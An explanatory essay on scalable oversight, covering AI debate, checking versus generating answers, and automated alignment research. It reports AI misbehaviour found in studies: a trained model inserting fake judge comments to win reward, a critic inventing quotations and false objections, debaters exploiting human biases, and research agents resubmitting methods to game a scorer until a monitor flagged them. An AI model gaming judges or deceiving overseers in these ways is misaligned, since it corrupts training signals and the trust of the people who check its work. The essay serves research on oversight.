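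How much debate seems to help also depends on what it is compared with. In some experiments, the researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, so it often has to argue for one it wouldn't have chosen. This makes consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant chose its own answer, and debate look better by comparison.

### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tested consultancy more fairly by having a stronger model argue for a solution it had written itself. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution before a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge saw each problem in full. The problems were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

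They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate improved this score over consultancy for three of five pairs of models:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
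| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 percent. A judge can therefore benefit from debate on problems it mostly can't solve. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

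Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only five pairs and the ones that benefited were also the most capable.

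A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further speeches made no measurable difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence about critiques than about the central claim. Nobody instructed a debater to lie, both sides could win, and neither had trained to beat the other. Longer debates might matter more if the critic had learned to invent objections, because its opponent would then need to reply.

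### Human judges and current models

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported on experiments with 507 non-expert human judges. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a private text to quote from.

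To test whether debate can correct a false belief, the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a similar design to compare debate with consultancy for people with differing beliefs about COVID-19.

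Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The debate group's gain looks larger partly because it started lower. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

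This experiment tests the central claim with people, because an honest and a dishonest debater could respond to each other. Judges sided with the honest debater only 57.6 percent of the time. The debaters also knew facts that the judges didn't, so the experiment resembles the hidden-text debates more than a test of superior reasoning.

Combining several judges' verdicts helped. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Judges who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for everyone in the debate and discussion groups. Developers could therefore discard uncertain verdicts, though they would have fewer to train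 on.

Models did not benefit from debate as reliably as people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent (a drop that could be chance), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of the larger models already answered about 85 percent or more correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. But the drops show that a debate can also lead a judge to abandon a correct answer, which is a problem for any developer who wants to replace a human judge with a model.

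### Can a debater exploit the judge's biases?

Carro and colleagues' debaters had instructions to argue for a side, but not to manipulate anyone. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when one side does manipulate people. In the experiment, 369 people each read a debate about a detective story they had not read, then decided which of two suspects was guilty. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither was allowed to invent facts.

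The researchers wrote a normal debate for each of four stories, then changed one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The changed speeches were longer, used more technical language, contained logical fallacies, or took advantage of people's tendency to rely too much on what they hear first. The researchers applied these tactics equally to the right and the wrong side. The changes moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but none of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect alone.

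This is evidence that people's verdicts depend on more than the merits of an argument, but it is a weak test of the central claim. The researchers changed one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were, so the opponent could not point out, for example, that the new argument contained a fallacy. Debate relies on that kind of reply. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. This suggests that a warning from the opponent could help, although people who notice manipulation may simply be better judges.

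The tactics may also be more effective than typical ones, because the researchers kept only speeches that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models. But the researchers told the debaters which tactics to use, and a debater trained on people's verdicts could find more effective ones.

Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41 percent when it spoke second. The speaking order never changed within a story, and there were only four stories, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the order. Participants who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Instructing judges to look for such evidence might help, but nobody has tested that here.

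*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and others, 2026), a much larger study, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After practising with a coaching tool, the experts could match an AI system that was limited to human response speed and message length.

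These persuasion results show that an AI system can change people's minds better than an expert can, but not that it can do so equally well for true and false claims when an equally capable opponent replies. Leike and colleagues asked in 2018, among other questions, whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are, and these results make that question more urgent. They also show why an unopposed adviser is risky. If both debaters are equally persuasive, the outcome may depend largely on whether the truth gives one of them an advantage.

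### Training debaters against a judge

All of these debate experiments with current models used ready-made debaters, but debate is meant to be a training method. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model being trained played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who argued that it was wrong. The judge decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. In a comparison run, Alice trained without an opponent.

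Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge, and her reward rose while her accuracy fell. She inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob, and by 30 percent of the way through training, she did this in about 90 percent of her solutions. With Bob, the judge's verdicts and Alice's answers stayed accurate for much longer. Her best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The more important benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without known answers, developers can't tell when to stop training.

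The judge could solve only 66.7 percent of the test problems, so the judge helped train a model that was better at the task than itself. This is direct evidence for the hope behind both 2018 proposals, although both models belong to the same family and the judge was not a person. Mathematics also has definite answers, and a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions of value or strategy.

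The experiment is less encouraging about the central claim. Bob has to attack every solution, so when Alice is right, he gains by misleading the judge. In early runs with no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They acknowledge that a short limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found that a critic learned to win with false objections, even as the solutions became more accurate.

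Bob bluffed more boldly when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate, and her solutions became almost as accurate as they had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from further speeches, but they had not trained their critics to win. A reply seems to help more when the critic has learned to lie and the judge is too weak to check the critique without help.

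Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob using the true answers, which would not be available in practice. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when that was his task, but he improved only slowly when his task was to convince a weaker judge of the right verdict. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues described between discrimination and critique.

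## Do language models check answers better than they produce them?

Both 2018 proposals leave much of the judging to models. A reward model scores most of an agent's behaviour, helper agents report on a stronger agent's work, and a trained model can stand in for the human judge of a debate. If these models could recognise a good answer only if they could have produced it themselves, they would be of little use for training a more capable system.

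Comparing a model's accuracy at checking answers with its accuracy at producing them can be misleading. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no checks right but almost never produces the answer to a long calculation, so higher accuracy at checking doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at it. For this reason, researchers often ask whether a model's checks can improve its answers.

### Measuring the gap

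Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that comes from giving more weight to answers that a checker scores highly. Let *f* be the model that generates answers and *g* the model that checks them, which may be the same model. For a question *x*, *f* gives each possible answer *y* with some probability. Multiplying this by a weight *w*, which depends on *g*'s score *s* for the answer, produces a new distribution:

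$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w\big(s_g(x,y)\big)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the new probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If *J* is the average quality of a model's answers, then

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In the simplest version, the weight is 1 for answers that pass the check and 0 for the rest. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers to a question are correct, and its check passes 90 percent of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so the share of correct answers rises from 60 to 73 percent, and the gap is 13 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest possible improvement. Here the largest possible improvement is 40 points, so the relative gap is about 32 percent.

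A model can have a positive gap even if it judges less accurately than it answers. Suppose 90 of its 100 answers are correct, and its check passes 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Only 78 of its 100 verdicts are right, but 95 percent of the answers that pass are correct. A positive gap therefore shows that the checks contain useful information, which is a weaker claim than Assumption 2.

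### Picking the best of many answers

Even a poor checker can be useful when answers are cheap to generate. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers and the checker's scores are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve, with correlation *ρ*. If *ρ* is 1, the scores rank the answers perfectly, and if it is 0, they say nothing about quality. An answer that scores 2 standard deviations above average is, on average, 2*ρ* standard deviations better than average. Picking the best-scored of *N* answers therefore gains

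$$\rho \; E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_N)]$$

standard deviations of quality, where the *Z*s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Answers | Gain with a perfect checker | Gain with *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

With 100 answers, the imperfect checker gains about as much as a perfect checker choosing from six. An answer 1.25 standard deviations above average is better than about 89 percent of the generator's answers. The checker need not be able to write even an average answer itself, since the formula only requires its scores to correlate with quality.

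The example doesn't cover training the generator against the checker. Under selection, *ρ* can stay the same because the generator doesn't change. Once training changes the generator, a high score can become a poor guide to quality, as with the bank manager's afternoon test. The correlation among the new answers may even be negative, so the formula with the old *ρ* no longer applies.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short stories that a judge scored against a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's stories did not consistently win more often against the original model's. Heavy selection can cause a milder form of this problem. When Song and colleagues had models compare their own answers in a knockout tournament, each round generally helped less than the one before. They attribute this to the surviving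 answers being more likely to benefit from the checker's mistakes.

### Mathematics and puzzles

Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of mathematics problems. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer, and the relative gap grew with the amount of compute used in pretraining.

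The gains were often modest. In one set of results, each of three checking methods raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and requiring answers to pass all three raised it by 3.65 points.

Sudoku should be an ideal case for checking, since large puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. On small four-by-four puzzles, checking raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8 to about 26 percent, but the smaller models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku. A particular model may be unable to perform a check even if it takes few steps in theory.

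Song and colleagues also trained models over several rounds on answers that had passed the models' own checks. The gap nearly disappeared after two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models were more often right on a single attempt but less likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts, possibly because they could not recognise correct answers that they rarely gave. A model can therefore improve for a while using its own judgment, but further progress probably needs outside information, such as human feedback.

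### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

In recursive reward modeling and debate, a model often has to judge the work of a stronger one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers caught a smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

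Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the checker passes 95 percent of the correct ones. If it rejects 68 percent of the wrong ones, about 92 percent of the solutions that pass are correct. If it rejects only 17 percent, this falls to about 82 percent, only slightly above the 80 percent without checking.

Zhou and colleagues looked at individual examples to find out why. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which revealed their mistakes. Strong models might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the finished solution looked sound.

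The checkers also seemed to work out their own solutions and compare them with the ones they were judging. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, so they rejected correct answers. Checking therefore depended partly on being able to solve the problem. Checking accuracy rose steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Replacing a small checker with GPT-4o also helped little when the answers came from a strong model.

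This is a serious problem for any plan that needs the checker to stay reliable as the agent improves. The main patterns also held for models trained to reason at length, although longer reasoning helped. But these checkers worked alone, and Elasky and colleagues found that a critic can help a weaker judge.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Song and colleagues expected no gap between checking and producing answers to trivia questions, because a model either learned a fact in training or didn't. They found almost none. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, and no model's checks improved its accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

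Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap when they controlled what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could recall it. With more training, recall usually caught up. Later training on unrelated facts made recall collapse, while recognition declined more gradually.

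They found a similar pattern in commercial models' knowledge of old basketball scores. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score half the time. It accepted the correct score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time. If Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one, the model therefore accepts only Alice's about 70 percent of the time, only Bob's about 2 percent of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Letting the models reason for longer did not meaningfully improve recall or recognition.

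Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap between checking and producing answers because the models had seen the trivia often enough to recall it as well as they could check it. This is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy of 41 percent, unless they had rarely seen the facts they got wrong.

Song and colleagues had models choose among their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues gave them answers to judge, and this difference may matter more. A model that would recognise the right name but never comes up with it gains nothing from choosing among its own answers. It is also likely to find its own mistakes the most plausible. A model that judges another system's answers is in a better position, as long as that system sometimes gives the right one.

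When the researchers changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but, when checking answers, accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A model like this, used as a judge, could approve outdated claims that it would not make itself.

### Judging one answer or writing the answer key

Developers now also have models write the rubrics, answer keys and tests that define a correct answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with judging a single answer. In one task, models received a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", then either judged words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. They were scored from 0 to 1, losing points if they left out correct words or included wrong ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model tested scored 0.60 for judging and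 0.26 for listing, while the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48.

The models scored about 0.99 when asked to write each rule as a short program, so they understood the rules. They had trouble producing the complete list at once. Their most common mistake was leaving something out, and they were also bad at noticing omissions when checking a list, detecting wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. This is a reason to doubt that a model will reliably notice when a user's evaluation leaves out something important, which Leike and colleagues hoped an agent could do.

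The problem was worse for code. Models that judged programs fairly well, with scores of 0.74 to 0.90, wrote tests that accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs. The tests often imposed requirements that the task did not include, much like the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a known correct program nearly eliminated these false rejections, but left only 5 to 39 percent of the sets. The models mostly chose good test inputs but got the expected outputs wrong.

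These results are for models that answered immediately. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its gap between judging and listing words fell from 0.26 to 0.01, but its tests for code did not improve. Reasoning did reduce a Claude Opus model's gap on code, from 0.27 to 0.10. More reasoning can therefore nearly close the gap when the task comes with a simple rule, but it helps less reliably when the model has to work out the requirements from a description.

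### Does a different model make a better checker?

A model that is confidently wrong may also approve its own mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave a model's answers to a second model and measured how much probability the second model assigned to their words. When they compared wrong answers with right ones on multiple-choice exam questions, the second model assigned less probability to the wrong answer about 73 percent of the time, where chance would be 50. The first model was more uncertain about its wrong answer than its right one only 59 percent of the time.

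On these questions, a checker of the same size from a different family could work as well as a much stronger one. Gorbett and Jana think this is because models with different training make different mistakes. If so, debate may work less well when the opponents are copies of the same model, since they will tend to overlook the same flaws.

On trivia, using a checker from a different model family was not enough. Checkers much more accurate than the generator scored 78 percent on average, while those about as accurate scored 59 percent. In one pair with nearly equal accuracy, the checker scored 42 percent, worse than chance, probably because the two models had the same gaps in knowledge.

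Gorbett and Jana tried two other ways to use the second model. Asking it whether an answer was correct worked barely better than chance on the exam questions. On mathematics problems, having it solve the problem and comparing the two answers reached 90 percent, compared with 62 percent for surprise. The best check on those problems was to solve them again, which gives little support to the idea that checking is easier. All the models were small, and no checker was less accurate than the model it checked, so the study doesn't show how well a weak judge can supervise a strong agent.

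### Writing and other subjective work

Motwani and colleagues found that two small models can pick better stories than they typically write, even though creative writing has no answer key. Each model wrote several stories from the same prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, usually rated the chosen story better than a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for the larger model.

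The researchers then used this ability for training. A frozen copy of the original model acted as the judge and compared pairs of stories, and the rubric gained a new criterion every 100 steps to make any one criterion harder to exploit. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and 70.5 percent of the time, people preferred its stories to the original model's. A judge can therefore train a better writer than itself, even on a task with no definite answers. But the original was a small model with a lot of room to improve, and the result depends on readers' preferences, which a model can also satisfy in superficial ways.

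Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, asked whether the models that answer users' requests best are also the best judges of such answers. They ranked 15 models on both abilities, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 for difficult, mostly technical requests and 0.84 for more open-ended ones. These figures exclude more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The correlation dropped significantly when those comparisons were included.

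These correlations do not show whether any model judges better than it writes. Even if every model judged much worse than it wrote, the best writers could still be the best judges, and the correlation would be high. The correlations do suggest that a weaker model will usually be a worse judge, which is a disadvantage for debates judged by a weaker model.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language tasks. On ten of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse than people at picking the right answer from several options. The paradox is that a person who wrote as well as these models would be expected to understand more. These results compare models with people, so they don't show that the models picked answers less well than they wrote them, even if they seem to show the opposite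 of a generation-verification gap. In the paper's image tests, the systems that picked images were more accurate than the one that made them.

The study also shows that a model's apparent ability to check answers depends heavily on how plausible the wrong answers are. When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of an article, it was always right if the wrong summaries were off-topic, but right only 19 percent of the time if they contained subtle errors. A debate judge will mostly face subtle errors, because a debater defending a wrong answer has an incentive to make it look right.

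### Will AI master whatever is easy to verify?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that how easily AI can be trained to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By his definition, a task is easy to verify if:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
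- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can be checked at once;
- the check closely tracks quality;
- the check can rank solutions, not only pass or fail them.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement, so Google's system AlphaEvolve can try enormous numbers of them and build on the best.

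Wei supports his claim by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks have trouble becoming popular, so this record is weak evidence of how AI does on hard-to-verify tasks. Motwani and colleagues report progress in fiction writing, which suggests that training can also work when people don't fully agree on what is good, though their judge could still compare many stories quickly.

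If Wei is right, AI will have what he calls a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on verifiable tasks than on tasks that are hard to verify. The 2018 proposals were meant largely for the second kind, such as running a company. A system could become very capable by training on code and mathematics, and people might then rely on it for decisions they cannot check. Its judges would have had much less practice evaluating such decisions than the system had solving problems.

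People can sometimes make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models can't yet do this reliably for code. For other tasks, preparation may not help much. Wei's example is a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but would take years to test. He thinks many scientific hypotheses are also harder to verify than to come up with.

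## Is research easier to evaluate than to do?

Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to come up with. If so, this could undermine the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which Leike defended in December 2022. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had claimed only that evaluation is easier than generation for "many tasks", and one of their examples was an agent that writes academic papers. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike applied the claim to alignment research too and made it one of his five reasons for optimism.

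He argued that people only need an AI system that can make more progress on alignment than they can and is aligned well enough for this narrow job. They do not need to find a complete solution to alignment. The system would produce most of the research, while people would evaluate it and discard anything they couldn't evaluate rigorously. Recursive reward modeling would then only have to scale to tasks as hard as alignment research, not indefinitely.

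In 2023, OpenAI formed a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work on alignment for superintelligent AI. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team wanted to solve the problem in four years by first building a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level.

Mistaken evaluations would be harmful under this plan, because developers would presumably use the research to build their next AI systems. Leike acknowledged that an AI system could try to gain power over people through its research, which would therefore need closer scrutiny.

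### Products, jobs and peer review

Besides formal problems and spectator sports, Leike pointed to consumer products, jobs and academic research as cases where evaluation is easier than generation. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, even for qualities like how nice a phone is to hold. Employers spend far less time evaluating employees than the employees spend working. If these evaluations contained no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped evaluations would outcompete the others.

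The argument about jobs shows at most that evaluation that takes little effort is better than none. A trader might make steady profits by taking a risk that ruins the bank once every ten years. Her annual reviews may be excellent for nine years, even if her reviewers correctly identify most of her weaker colleagues.

Leike admitted that academic research is notoriously difficult to evaluate and that people over-optimise measures such as citation counts. But he thought peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, still contained a lot of useful information. He estimated that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12 in total. Yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept them.

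His introduction says the principle is also true for alignment research, but he later writes that the evidence does not imply this, though it is "gesturing very heavily towards this". He also suggests, in a question, that we would count it against automating alignment research if reviewers agreed no more often than chance.

### How much did the committees agree?

The 77 percent figure comes from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, describe. The organisers had two independent committees review each of 882 papers. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, an average of 22.7 percent. Their published totals give the following breakdown:

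| Decision | Papers | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 99 | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Only one accepts | 203 | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Both reject | 580 | 65.8% | 59.7% |

Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rates, would therefore agree 64.9 percent of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. A standard correction for this divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

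$$\frac{0.770 - 0.649}{1 - 0.649} \approx 0.34$$

On this scale, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The committees did better than chance, as Leike said, and jointly accepted about twice as many papers as random committees would have. But one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) also concludes that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review process.

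Leike also compared the committees with people rating answers for OpenAI, who agree with each other 70 to 80 percent of the time. But the committees' 77 percent is within that range, and the two figures aren't comparable without knowing how often each group would agree by chance. If the raters were choosing between two equally likely options, 75 percent agreement would be 0.5 on the chance-corrected scale.

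His other figure, 94 percent agreement on which papers to choose for talks or special mention, is even more misleading. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. The agreement is high because neither committee chose most of the papers, and random choices would have produced almost the same figure.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right, since both could miss the same error or favour the same fashionable topic. Suppose, generously, that each paper either deserves acceptance or doesn't, and that each committee errs independently and equally often on both kinds. The results would then imply that each committee was right about 87 percent of the time. But only about 13 percent of papers would deserve acceptance, so about half of the accepted papers would not deserve it. For automated research, the error rate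 among accepted papers matters more than overall accuracy, because people would go on to use the accepted work.

Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in some disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. When surveyed about the disputed papers, committee members called the paper borderline in 48 percent of responses. This is a reason not to treat every disagreement as an error, but borderline cases provide little evidence about whether reviewers can detect serious flaws.

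The 12 hours of reviewing also don't include a full check of the paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. So the experiment supports a narrow version of Leike's claim, that judging whether a paper will get into NeurIPS takes much less work than writing one that does. It doesn't show that 12 hours is enough to find out whether a paper's conclusions are true.

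### Is alignment more like mathematics or philosophy?

In 2022, readers discussed an earlier post by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One objected that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them. Another replied that this problem is more serious in some fields than in others. In mathematics, physics and computer science, they said, recognising a good idea is much easier than having one, even without a formal statement of the problem, but it may not be much easier in fields that depend on complicated judgments. They thought alignment was "somewhere in the middle", with some kinds of alignment research easier to evaluate than others.

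The first commenter answered that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because researchers there have found robust definitions of what they study. Alignment researchers do not yet have such definitions for what they care about. The reply was that a robust definition is much easier to recognise than to invent, and that "recognition is not trivial" is a weaker claim than "recognition is as hard as generation".

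Several commenters discussed a counting argument. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, a proposal picked at random from those that look good would work about one time in 10³⁰. The numbers are invented, and nobody picks proposals at random. One commenter pointed out that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people. But people can partly trust the process that led to their own ideas, and they may not be able to trust the process that led to an AI system's ideas.

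Wentworth, who had objected to drawing broad lessons from P ≠ NP, later described the ease of verification as a central disagreement between himself and Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guessed that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, though some readers replied that Christiano does not believe this. In the discussion, Wentworth gave the example of a desk and chair that seem comfortable but leave the user with a sore neck hours later. The user may not realise that the height of the screen is to blame. He argued that AI systems and alignment research similarly have important properties that are not easy to verify.

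A critic answered that the most important property of a chair, that you can sit on it, is easy to verify. This is a good argument about chairs, but it doesn't help much with alignment research if one undetected flaw can make a whole proposal unsafe. The critic also said that being able to verify some properties makes people safer, which is true even if Wentworth is right about the rest.

Leike distinguished two versions of the claim in the 2022 discussion. In the strong version, people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones without help, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was unlikely. In the weak version, people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he was fairly optimistic about this. He also said that rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, since an AI system can always produce more.

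### Would human researchers have the same problem?

Leike argued that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to do, this is bad news for human researchers too. Someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it, and every AI developer would have to find a solution independently.

One commenter expected the opposite problem, that people would be too easy to convince. Many informal arguments in the history of philosophy and cryptography persuaded people despite hidden flaws. The commenter's example was AES, a widely used encryption method. Designing it may have taken only about a tenth as much work as learning what makes such a method secure, and nobody has yet proved that it is secure. Another participant still thought that recognising a good encryption method is clearly easier than inventing one.

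A second reply was that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but people are unlikely to have selected them for looking safe when they aren't. Reviewers rely on the author's good intentions without noticing, which they can't do with an AI system whose intentions are in question. So people might be able to evaluate each other's research well enough but not an AI system's. Leike's point shows that human researchers need some way to evaluate research, but not that the same way would work for research by an AI system.

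### Research with a measurable target

Mathematical research is the easiest to evaluate. Leike gave the example of an AI system that takes a formal statement and produces a proof or a counterexample, which a simple program can check. The recent proofs of VP ≠ VNP came in this form. People still have to check the formal statement and decide whether the result is worth having, but they don't have to trust the author.

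Some alignment research has a measurable target too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to two days. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small model, and received a score from a separate program.

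The score combined three to five tests of the same behaviour. For each test, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another scores 20 percent. If it makes no progress on one test, it scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single test. In a comparison where agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

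For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed something. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts.

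In another experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This resembles Leike's hope that an AI system would help align its successor, but only for behaviours that people already knew how to test.

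The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. People had already done much of the evaluation by choosing and validating the tests, and there would be no test for an unknown kind of failure.

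### Research whose worth is the question

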